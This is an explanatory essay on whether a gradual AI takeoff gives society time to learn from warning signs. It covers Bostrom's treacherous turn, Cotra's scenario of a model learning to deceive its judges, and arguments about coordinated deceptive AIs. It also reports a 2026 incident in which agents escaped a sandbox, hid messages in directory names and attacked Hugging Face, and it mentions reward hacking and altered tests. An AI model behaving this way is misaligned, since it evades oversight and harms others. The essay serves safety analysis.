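# Whether societies learn from early signs of AI danger, and what that means for the safety of a slow takeoff

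## The claim that gradual AI progress gives society time to learn

In debates about AI, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a minor influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Researchers have argued for years about how long this period will last, which is a separate question from when it will begin. Many think a slow takeoff would be safer. They reason that weak systems would go wrong before strong ones existed, so people could find and fix the faults and enter the dangerous stage better prepared.

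A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives jailbreaking as a small example of this learning. When users find a way to make a language model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, the developer can fix the weakness in the next version. In a slow takeoff, developers could keep doing this. In a fast one, they might have to fix every weakness before release, because the system could soon be too powerful to modify safely.

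Some people conclude from this that advanced AI should be built early. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a takeoff starting soon would be more gradual, and that time during a takeoff is more useful than time before it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) The world plausibly has less spare computing power now than it will have later, so a sudden software advance would have less hardware to spread to. A moratorium on large training runs might backfire because unused computing power would accumulate. The post acknowledges that other safety gains could outweigh these considerations. The argument also depends heavily on whether people would use the extra time.

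### How long a slow takeoff might last

The word "slow" has caused a lot of confusion. A note by Daniel Kokotajlo for the research group AI Impacts gives two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined the term economically in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling.

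An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, it must grow by about 19% a year, and to double in one, it must grow by 100%. Even Christiano's slow takeoff therefore involves growth far outside modern experience. He calls it slow because AI that is merely very powerful transforms the world before AI far beyond human ability arrives.

Kokotajlo also searched estimates of gross world product for any faster takeoff than this, looking for doublings that did not follow an earlier doubling up to four times as long. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, where the records are sparse. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first in about five thousand years, which is a reason to find it surprising but hardly to rule it out.

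A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still be over quickly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple example. Suppose that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The whole economy first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total then goes from twice human output to four times. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1% of human output. Over those four years, the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 times human output, which is just short of a doubling, but ordinary growth in human output pushes it past one. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, because the economy doubled over four years before it first doubled in one, even though AI went from 1% of human output to three times human output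 in five years.

Forecasts also suggest that gradual progress could still be fast. In an older estimate, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson put the chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them in less than five years at about 60%, even if progress was continuous. He put the chance that it would take less than one year at about 15%. In 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, described the slow view as one in which AI still speeds up its own improvement, but more gradually, because physical industry has to be automated as well as software. On that view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years of the automation of science. She suspects that most people who worry little about AI expect no takeoff at all.

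Not everyone accepts that economic output is the right thing to watch. In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. If he is right, output will not double over four years first, and people watching economic statistics will see no warning in them.

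### What the extra time is supposed to provide

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna listed three advantages of a slow takeoff in order to question them.

Krakovna described three opportunities that gradual AI progress gives institutions. They can learn from what went wrong during large changes caused by less advanced AI. They can act on warning signs, taking precautions while these are still easy. And they can agree in time that a serious problem exists, which matters because some measures need many governments and companies to act together. Krakovna thought that the coronavirus pandemic had offered the world all three opportunities and that most institutions had wasted them. She concluded that without better institutions, it was unclear that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one.

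All three advantages are opportunities, and people have to take them. One can see how much this asks by following a single fault from a precursor system, meaning an AI less capable than the ones people fear, whose behaviour they use to judge what later systems will do. For the fault to make later systems safer, five things must happen:

1. The fault shows in the precursor system.
2. Someone notices it.
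3. The people responsible put it down to a general cause and not a local bug.
4. Action follows in time.
5. The remedy holds for stronger systems.

A fault in an AI system may never give an early sign. Yudkowsky objected to Christiano that a technical forerunner need not produce a proportionate share of the later effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical at the University of Chicago, the pile was almost critical but did not produce nearly as much power. In his more troubling AI example, two systems of similar ability may behave very differently. A system that can conceal 95% of what its actions mean has a reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that is certain of concealing everything has a reason to act.

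Diagnosis is probably the easiest step to overlook. Suppose a developer finds that a coding model has passed a test by altering it. The developer can forbid that particular trick, or ask whether the training rewards any trick that works. Either response can stop the model from altering tests, but only the second has much chance of helping when a later model finds a trick nobody has thought of.

Krakovna pointed out that an adequate response may have to come before there is consensus, so people who act early look as if they are panicking. The speed of AI progress leaves even less time to respond. A remedy that works on earlier systems can also fail later, because general AI may differ from them in the very property the remedy depended on. Similarly, lessons from SARS did not fit a virus that spreads without symptoms.

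Nobody has measured the probabilities of these five steps, so the numbers here are only an illustration. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. To get an 80% chance overall, each step needs about 96%.

Multiplying the figures is strictly correct if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps succeeded. If the figures are averages over all situations, multiplying them can mislead, because the steps are not independent. A developer that looks hard for faults is also more likely to diagnose them well and act on them. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be good, with a 95% chance of success at each step, or poor, with a 65% chance. The average at each step is still 80%, but the chance that every step succeeds rises to about 44%.

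If each warning independently has a 33% chance of leading to a lasting remedy, three warnings give about a 70% chance that at least one does. This is the best reason for optimism about a slow takeoff, which should supply more warnings than a fast one. But the outcomes are connected. In the example with good and poor institutions, three warnings raise the chance from 44% to 65%, whereas independent outcomes would have raised it to 83%. The gain is smaller because institutions that mishandle the first warning have about a four in five chance of being the poor kind, and the same institutions will handle the next one.

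Even 33% may be better than what a takeoff of a few days would offer, since the chain could hardly begin in that time. But this comparison assumes that a failed warning leaves people no worse off than before. If it leaves them more confident, the extra time also has a downside.

### Warning signs, near misses and warning shots

People use the terms "warning sign", "near miss" and "warning shot" loosely, but the differences between them affect the step at which learning is likely to fail. A warning sign is any observation that should raise the estimated danger of later systems, whether or not anyone was harmed. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because of luck or a working safeguard. A warning shot is a striking event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that could move people to act on a larger danger.

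In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a team inside the company saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), showed that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

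Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, describes what could be called a near miss. The agents had been using an internal software store as a message board, writing files there and reading one another's. They had also found a way to send internet requests through it. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, and the response happened to clear the board, which the response team did not know existed. The unauthorised network had lost its means of communication by luck. By 8 July the agents had a new board, with messages encoded in directory names. One could dispute whether this was a near miss, since the harm arrived a few days later, but it does show that people cannot learn from a lucky escape they don't know about.

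METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that 1,206 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and that more than 700 had joined in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI, in its account of 26 August, called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, agreed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She doubted that another warning this clear would come in time, since later groups of agents could hide their actions better and companies could gloss over what they found.

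People who call the incident a warning may still disagree about what it warns of. OpenAI traced it to four patterns in the agents' behaviour, including reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, whom Muncaster quotes, blamed the people who designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running. Both explanations could be true, but someone who accepts only Thomas's will tighten procedures and may leave the training unchanged.

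### What different kinds of evidence can show

Arguments can show that a step might fail and how, but they give little indication of how often. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as the effect of a lucky escape on the next decision, usually with small stakes and over a short time. Accident statistics give rates in fields where failures are frequent enough to count. Case histories trace a warning from the first symptom to the reform or the disaster, though whoever picks the case generally knows how it ended. Current events are the most direct evidence about AI but also the least complete, since a reaction that looks strong after two months may be gone after two years. Surveys record what people believe and say they would support, which can differ from what they do.

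## How a run of safe systems builds confidence

Extra time could also do harm if there are few failures to learn from. Each system that works well gives people a reason to trust the next one, and after enough successes, anyone who still worries looks foolish. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence*.

### Bostrom's scenario

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a book extract, Bostrom imagines AI spreading gradually through ordinary work. It drives trains and trucks, runs household robots and flies military drones. Most of this goes well, but occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians, and investigators trace the accident to an error of judgement by the AI. Some people call for tighter regulation, while others want smarter systems with more common sense.

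Development continues, and the smarter systems turn out to be safer. Cars with better navigation have fewer accidents, and drones with better aim kill fewer bystanders. People conclude from good statistics that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is".

Then a group of researchers starts to succeed at building general machine intelligence. They test their AI in a sandbox, and its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent. By this point critics have almost no arguments left, because earlier alarms about robots were repeatedly wrong and the trend in the data supports the project. Large industries and many scientific careers depend on AI, and researchers who have worked towards this for most of a century will not stop when they are about to succeed. The sandbox results are as good as they could be, so the researchers release the AI, and it turns on them.

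Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for an AI cooperating while it is weak and acting against people once it is strong enough. *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum reference entry, attributes the change to two abilities an AI might gain: taking by force what it previously had to trade for, and resisting people who try to shut it down or change its goals. Until it has these abilities, an AI does best by seeming friendly, whatever it wants.

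Trucks and drones become safer as they become more skilled because their accidents come from a lack of skill, as when a truck misjudges a gap. But more skill makes an AI more dangerous if its goals conflict with its owners' goals. Accident statistics from the early period measure the lack of skill and contain almost no information about goals, so they are poor evidence that more skilled AIs will be safe.

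In some versions of the scenario, the AI doesn't plan from the start to betray people. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years it can do this only by being useful and charming. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, in a sense, but still misled everyone. In a stranger version, an AI lets itself fail in a way that reassures its engineers. They shut it down, think they have learned something, and place more trust in a successor with similar goals.

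A serious objection to Bostrom's argument is that it makes good behaviour worthless as evidence. If a friendly AI and a hostile one would behave alike, no amount of testing could tell them apart, and people could suspect the systems they already use of biding their time. Today's language models also seem unlike the AI in Bostrom's story. They are fairly general and mostly do what people ask, and it is hard to believe that a model drafting an email is doing so as part of a long plan. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also did not wait until they were unstoppable.

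These facts are evidence against the purest form of the scenario, in which nothing goes visibly wrong before the end. They are weaker evidence about a future system that can plan much further ahead. But anyone who makes this argument should be able to say roughly when good behaviour stops being informative, which Bostrom's story does not settle.

### Confidence without a deceptive AI

People could become overconfident even if no AI ever deceived anyone. Suppose AI enters daily life over a decade or two and each improvement passes without a catastrophe. The people who predicted one at every stage will look alarmist. This is partly fair, and some of the added confidence in AI comes from learning. If someone says that systems of a certain ability will probably be catastrophic, and those systems are not, that person's next prediction deserves less trust.

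Gradual adoption also makes stopping harder. A hospital that has used AI to read scans for ten years may no longer employ enough radiologists to do the work without it. Societies have given up technologies before, but usually because the harm was visible and continuing, or because they had little to lose. Dangerous AI may fit neither case, because it could be extremely useful right up to the point where it becomes dangerous.

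Small steps may get less scrutiny, too. Physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they calculated the risk before the first test. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reviewed similar fears about its collider. Both projects had a moment when the danger would begin, so people knew when to check. A slow takeoff may have no such moment. If each model is only slightly better than the last, people who accepted one version have no obvious reason to demand a full review of the next.

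None of this is inevitable. AI could end up like nuclear power, which everyone assumes needs elaborate precautions. That might happen after a large accident that wasn't global, or people might become more careful once AI controlled something as vital as the electrical grid.

Reliability encourages people to stop checking. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answers by hand, because the person is far more likely to make a mistake than the calculator. This is sensible, but it means that nearly everyone would miss a calculator's errors if they were rare and subtle. Psychologists have studied this complacency in the laboratory. Diane Vaughan describes a similar complacency in organisations, which she calls normalization of deviance, where they come to accept a breach of their own safety standard because nothing bad has followed.

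### What a record without failures can show

People judging a run of safe AI systems must decide how much confidence a clean record justifies, as surgeons must when a new operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, recommends the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients had a complication, one can be 95% confident that the chance of one is at most about 3/n.

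It is easy to derive. If p is the chance of failure in one trial, the chance of n trials in a row without failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the upper bound, one looks for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when n is large, p is about 3/n.

Cook (2010) applies the rule to proofreading in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. If a reader finds no typos in 20 pages, the chance of a typo on any page is probably below 15%. After 200 clean pages, the bound falls to 1.5%. It keeps falling with more clean pages but never reaches zero.

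Even a low bound on the failure rate can allow a lot of harm. A million conversations without a serious failure would put the rate below about three in a million. If people then held a billion conversations with the same system, there could be 3,000 serious failures.

Deciding what counts as a trial is harder. A developer may have a billion safe conversations with its current model but only five generations of models behind it, and for a question about the next generation, the relevant number is arguably five. The exact bound for five trials is about 45% per generation. (The 3/n shortcut would give 60%, because it works badly for small numbers.) Even 45% assumes that the sixth generation resembles the first five, but developers build each generation to be more capable than the last, and in Bostrom's scenario the assumption fails.

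With so little data, people's conclusions depend heavily on what they believed beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. Some priors are meant to express ignorance, but Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that these can produce conflicting estimates when nobody has seen a failure. For example, one common prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After five safe trials, it gives a 14% chance of failure on the sixth. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% and gives about 8%.

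Winkler and his co-authors also warn that a deliberately cautious estimate can backfire when people use it in later calculations. Suppose a new operation has succeeded 20 times out of 20 and an old one is known to fail 5% of the time. A hospital that used the 15% upper bound as its estimate of the new operation's failure rate would reject it. The prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an estimate of about 4.5%, slightly better than the old operation's rate. Winkler and his co-authors prefer candour, by which they mean putting all available information into the prior. For AI, this would include theoretical arguments about why later systems might differ from earlier ones.

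### Ten levels of capability

The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but in Bostrom's argument the danger lies at some unknown level of capability, and people are moving towards it.

Suppose someone is 50% sure that AI will be safe at every level, and splits the other 50% equally among ten levels at which it might fail. Before anyone builds anything, the chance of failure at each level is therefore 5%.

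Now suppose that the first five levels turn out to be safe. This rules out half of the ways in which AI could have failed, which had a combined chance of 25%. What remains is the 50% chance that AI is always safe and a 25% chance that it fails at one of the last five levels. These have to add up to 100% again, so one divides each by 75%:

- The chance that AI fails at some level is 25/75, or about 33%.
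- The chance that it fails at level six is 5/75, or about 6.7%.

After five safe levels, the overall danger has fallen from 50% to 33%, while the danger of the next step has risen from 5% to 6.7%. The overall danger falls because five safe levels are evidence that AI is safe at every level. But if AI does fail somewhere, it must now be at one of the five remaining levels, so the failure is more likely to come at level six than it seemed at the start. After nine safe levels, only level ten remains, so both figures are about 9%.

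The figure rises because people have ruled out alternatives, not because level six was always more dangerous than level one. At the beginning, the figure for level six was 5%, the same as for any other level.

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) tested how well people understand this kind of problem. Students were asked to imagine looking for a letter that had an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. With each empty drawer they open, the letter becomes less likely to be in the desk but more likely to be in the next drawer. Of 61 students who answered this problem and a similar one about waiting for a bus, 35 saw that the chance of eventual success falls, 27 saw that the chance of success at the next step rises, and only 12 got both right. Several students refused to change the 80% figure at all, as if it were a property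 of the desk.

The researchers then tried a version with ten drawers, two of them locked to represent the chance that the letter is somewhere else. In a group of 54, a third now found the right numbers, but none of them could apply the idea to the bus. The same method works for AI. Suppose there are twenty drawers, ten of them locked, and the failure is equally likely to be in any of them. After five drawers have been opened and found empty, fifteen remain, of which five can still be opened. The chance that the failure is in one of those five is 5/15, and the chance that it is in the next one opened is 1/15.

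Falk and colleagues also describe police who search a neighbourhood, house by house, for an escaped prisoner. With each empty house, the police should become less sure that he is there and more alert at the next door. A society working its way up through levels of AI would do well to copy them. It might not, because people notice and feel good about the fall in total danger rather than the rising risk of the next step. If they relax their precautions at level six because the total danger has dropped by a third, they do so just as the next step has become a third riskier.

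The rise in short-run danger depends on the prior, however. The figures below come from the same calculation with different starting beliefs.

| Starting belief | Total danger at the start | Total danger after five safe levels | Danger of level one at the start | Danger of level six after five safe levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% danger, spread evenly over ten levels | 10% | 5.3% | 1% | 1.05% |
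| 50% danger, spread evenly over ten levels | 50% | 33% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 90% danger, spread evenly over ten levels | 90% | 82% | 9% | 16.4% |
| 50% chance that AI is the dangerous kind, which fails 20% of the time at every level, with no last level | 50% | 25% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 50% danger, spread evenly over levels six to ten | 50% | 50% | 0% | 10% |

Someone who began at 10% has little reason to worry more about level six than about level one. Someone who began at 90% should worry much more about level six than about level one, and only slightly less overall than they did at the start. So two people can watch the same five safe systems, reason correctly, and still disagree about as much as before.

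How the danger is spread across levels matters even more. In the fourth row, dangerous AI has the same chance of failing at every level, and there is no level by which it must have failed. Each safe level then lowers both figures, so relaxing a little is reasonable. The last row is a simple version of the treacherous turn. Here AI never fails before level six, so five safe levels were certain and provide no evidence of safety. The total danger stays at 50%, and the chance of disaster rises from zero at level five to one in ten at level six.

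Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Much of the disagreement about safe records is about this question, and the records cannot resolve it.

### Repairs that remove the symptom

Developers help produce the safety record that people observe, because they repair the faults they find. If a repair removes the visible fault but leaves its cause, the record improves more than the system does.

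In a hypothetical example, a company uses AI to run its warehouses and rewards it when stock reports look good. The AI falsifies a report. The company finds out, adds surprise inspections and penalises false reports. A later version passes the inspections by moving goods just ahead of the inspector, so the company installs cameras. Each repair is sensible and works. But the company still rewards good reports, and the remaining ways to get them without good stock are the ones that the inspections and cameras miss.

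Suppose there were originally 100 ways to cheat and the company can detect 95 of them. After it has dealt with all 95, detected cheating has fallen by 100% and possible cheating by 95%, so the warehouses really are better run. But managers may see a record of zero and stop looking, even though the remaining five ways are by definition the hardest to find.

On a larger scale, this could end badly even without a dramatic betrayal. In one scenario, AI systems come to run most of the economy, and people can no longer follow the details, so they judge by results. They add sensors, then auditors, then AI systems that audit the auditors, and they fix every problem that shows up in a report. Critics who warn about what the reports leave out can no longer separate real problems from imaginary ones, and people tire of hearing them. If the systems then fail in a way that corrupts the reports, people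 will have no other warning. This scenario assumes quite a lot, since work on making AI safe would have to fall behind for years, even with capable AI helping.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a powerful model called Alex on many kinds of task and rewards it largely according to human judgement. When Magma's researchers notice bad behaviour, they change the training data or the rewards, train Alex again and test whether the behaviour has gone. Cotra expects this to remove most everyday faults, such as making prejudiced remarks or deleting code. In her scenario, Alex eventually passes every safety test Magma can devise.

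Cotra worries that training could teach Alex to deceive its human judges, who make mistakes and will sometimes reward it more for telling them what they want to hear than for being honest. A model that understands its situation well enough would do best by behaving well wherever people might catch it and taking advantage elsewhere, which Cotra calls playing the training game. Even with better tests and more careful judges, this strategy would earn more reward than honesty unless they removed every case in which deception earns more, and then the two would only earn the same.

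Suppose Alex tries to escape human control too early and Magma catches it. Magma's easiest response is a large penalty. Cotra thinks this would make Alex more patient, because an attempt that succeeded before anyone could punish it would still bring the largest reward. Magma would then see less bad behaviour, but it would have wasted one of the clearest warnings it was likely to get.

Cotra argued that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead with only obvious safety measures and this style of training scales far enough. She did not think her simplified story was the most likely course of events. Some researchers told her that training might favour honesty because honesty is simpler to learn. She was not persuaded, though neither side had a decisive experiment.

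Her point about evidence seems right regardless. If ordinary safety work succeeds, researchers will find faults in weak models, train them out and gradually stop finding new ones. They will see the same thing if models learn to anticipate the tests. Evidence should change someone's mind only to the extent that it is more likely under one view than the other, and this evidence may be about equally likely under both. Current models do sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so the problem is no longer purely hypothetical.

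### Would a weak system give itself away?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thinks a treacherous turn would be too difficult for a young AI. In a 2016 passage quoted on the Alignment Forum, he argues that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because keeping lies consistent quickly becomes complicated. An AI that tried to fake them would make clumsy mistakes that exposed it while it was still weak. People sometimes call this a "sordid stumble".

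*Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, the paper behind his view, proposes that an AGI would probably adopt human values sincerely if people taught it interactively, through experience, as its intelligence grew towards the human level. According to an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, such a system would also want to keep those values as it grew, because humans would want it to. If so, five safe levels would be good evidence that the sixth would be safe too, because the same values would carry over.

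Whether to expect a stumble or a turn depends partly on how long an AI spends in the period when it can think of deceiving people but is not yet good at it. Suppose that each serious test during this period has a 20% chance of exposing the deception. The AI would then get through three tests undetected about half the time, but ten tests only 11% of the time. A slow takeoff would lengthen this period, so on this point Goertzel's reply is also an argument for going slowly.

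This argument has two gaps. First, Bostrom's AI with the happy sponsor has no lies to keep straight in its early years, because it has not yet thought of the electrodes, so it could get through the whole awkward period without a stumble. Second, a stumble helps only if people understand what they have seen. If they penalise the act, as Magma does, they may turn a clumsy deceiver into a careful one. An argument on the Alignment Forum also gives reason to doubt that values are the easy part, because many tasks reward an AI for becoming more capable but few reward it for having exactly human goals.

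### Why small steps might still help

The other, more practical reply is that the less a new system differs from one known to be safe, the less likely it is to be suddenly catastrophic. Engineers who move in small steps can compare each system with its predecessor and have a better chance of noticing when something changes. One participant in *the problem*, a LessWrong discussion, guessed that three years of work with AI close to human level would make a takeover look about three times less likely, though also much harder to analyse. Many people seem to share the intuition.

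Many small steps can add up to a large risk. If AI development takes 50 steps and each has a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%. A single leap with a 39% risk would be no worse. Nearly all of the benefit of going slowly comes from what people learn along the way. If that learning makes each step 10% less risky than the one before, the total risk falls to about 9.5%.

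A small step is also hard to define. A new model might score only slightly higher than its predecessor on every benchmark, yet be the first that could copy itself to another company's computers, or the first that could stop its operators from shutting it down. That is a small step in capability, but after it an AI may no longer have any reason to behave well.

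## The dispute over whether warnings would be recognised

Goertzel expects a deceptive AI to give itself away while it is weak, whereas Bostrom expects it to wait until it is strong. Both consider a single AI. By the time AI is dangerous, companies will probably be running a huge number of copies of a few systems, so the chance of an early failure depends partly on how alike those systems are.

### Would warnings come?

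In 2020, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued that the advanced AIs in use at any one time will probably be very similar. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so a company that has trained one can afford to run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train their own. Those that do train their own, such as a government that distrusts foreign systems, will copy the method that already worked, because failure would be very expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, and this tends to pass on faults from one generation to the next.

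Hubinger cared most about similarity in alignment, meaning how well an AI's goals match the ones its developers intended. If systems are similar in this respect, nearly all will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned. If they are misaligned and have learned to hide it, copies of one system could easily cooperate, wait for the best moment and turn on people all at once. A lone deceiver might act too early because it expects its developer to replace it with an AI with different goals, but a deceiver can wait if its replacement would have the same goals.

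Hubinger therefore expected no warning shot for deception by default. His argument also applies to a slow takeoff with many competing companies, because their AIs could still all behave well until they all stopped doing so.

Another researcher in the same discussion agreed that AIs would share algorithms but doubted that they would share goals, since companies adapt them to very different tasks. The researcher also drew a comparison with humans, who deceive each other at every level of skill and are known to do so because the clumsy ones get caught. Nobody expects a person to avoid lying until he can take over the world. If AI gets better at deception gradually, there should be a period of clumsy AI deceivers too. For example, an AI might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money and spend it on something else.

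A third participant thought that warnings could fail to appear even if every ability grew smoothly. To take over, an AI must be able to seize power, deceive people, and judge whether it is strong enough to win. If AIs become good at deception and at judging their own strength before they are able to seize power, the first one to attempt a takeover will have correctly judged that it will succeed. Sailors planning a mutiny similarly keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain may never see a failed mutiny before a successful one.

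The critic accepted this for attempts to take over the world, but not for smaller deceptions. The critic's estimates were conditional on gradual progress, and on developers not having solved the problem by the time AIs capable of each kind of damage are doing a significant amount of work. Under those conditions, the critic gave a 95% chance of deceptions that do minor damage, such as a cleaning robot sweeping dust under a rug when it knows the owner would object, 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement, 60% for a major event that would be huge news, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world.

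Part of this dispute was about what "warning shot" meant. Hubinger reserved the term for a deployed system that causes obvious harm, and did not count deception that researchers find in a laboratory. He said that studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory differs from having Chernobyl as an example. The critic counted anything that could bring experts to agree. They disagreed more about how much it would take to persuade people than about what AIs would do.

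Later events have mostly supported the critic on clumsy deception. Researchers have caught models cheating on coding problems and pretending to share their trainers' aims. It is less clear which side the Hugging Face attack supports. Hubinger was right that AIs could easily coordinate with each other, but he expected either all of them or none to turn on people, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents did not join the attack.

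Developers also replace their models often, so a misaligned model has less to gain by waiting, unless it expects its successor to share its goals. A model may be very good at some things and poor at others, and so misjudge its chances. These are reasons to expect more early failures than the older arguments implied, but they don't show that a more skilled deceiver would fail early.

### What a weak AI's failure would seem to prove

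In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody could stop a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) once it had turned on people. Any AI disaster that people survive will therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and people can blame the disaster on that weakness.

Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that the danger always came from bad people and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, the companies might say that a smarter AI would have recognised the trick. In both cases, they would be using the disaster as a reason to build more capable AI, much as people do with the truck crashes in Bostrom's scenario.

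Yudkowsky and Soares also think that many warning signs have already passed. Around 2010, people would say that the world would take notice if an AI were ever seen lying to its creators or trying to escape. AIs have since done both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug". They admit the tests were contrived and the AIs misbehaved only some of the time. But they expect each slightly better attempt to seem like old news because people have already heard about the last one.

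### The smoke-filled room

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky had explained why people might fail to act. He begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

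If three students each had a 75% chance of responding and acted independently, at least one would respond about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25^3). Somebody responded in only three of the eight groups (38%). Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each student tries to appear calm while checking on the others, who are also trying to appear calm. He says a fire alarm solves this, even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

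Yudkowsky argues that there will be signs of approaching AGI, but none clear enough to end argument about them, and that experts near the work are poor guides to timing. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel that thought AGI was far off to name the least impressive thing AI certainly couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of the panelists offered tentative answers.

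MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, quoted the essay's conclusion that people who wait for certainty will at best act too late to help much, and on average will not act until it is essentially over.

Most of the essay is about signs that AGI is near, but one passage applies to disasters as well. Yudkowsky imagines a country that uses a nine-digit number as the password for everyone's bank accounts. When a hundred million of these numbers leak, he doesn't expect the country to fix the problem, because a country competent enough to fix it would not have set up the system. He calls this the law of continued failure. He allows that an institution that already does nearly everything right can learn from a shock, so his claim is about institutions that are far from competent. The law doesn't establish whether AI companies and governments are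 that far from competent.

Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date can imagine that everyone else shares that estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, they were hesitating mostly because of what other people think, rather than because of their own uncertainty.

### Do people need an alarm?

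Katja Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but not with the part about alarms. Real fire alarms often fail to get people moving. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an added alarm, people sitting with actors still stayed put. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals. Grace isn't sure that social awkwardness explains those deaths.

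If people sometimes ignore fire alarms, an alarm can't make it obvious to everyone that leaving is acceptable. Grace suspects that alarms help in a smaller way, by giving a cautious person something objective to point to. A hypochondriac, for example, is easier to believe with a reading from a medical device than with only a feeling.

More importantly, Grace thinks societies rarely deal with danger by waiting for an alarm. Evidence accumulates, people argue, and a few of them risk looking foolish, which makes speaking up less embarrassing for the next person. For example, people came to accept that the earth is round without any single event that made everyone admit it. Grace accepts that embarrassment slows this process, and she does not think the process is obviously good enough for AI. But she thinks the remedy is to reduce the embarrassment, and that people can do this.

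A slow takeoff would help more if Grace is right that every year adds some concern, because concern would have longer to catch up with the danger. Yudkowsky expects people to be about as unsure at the end as they are now, in which case the extra years would add little.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 fits her account better than Yudkowsky's. It prompted a lot of activity among policymakers, and many people began to talk openly about risks they would once have been embarrassed to mention. But much of that early policy work did not last, and experts still disagree about how near the danger is, as Yudkowsky said they would.

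### The same event, read two ways

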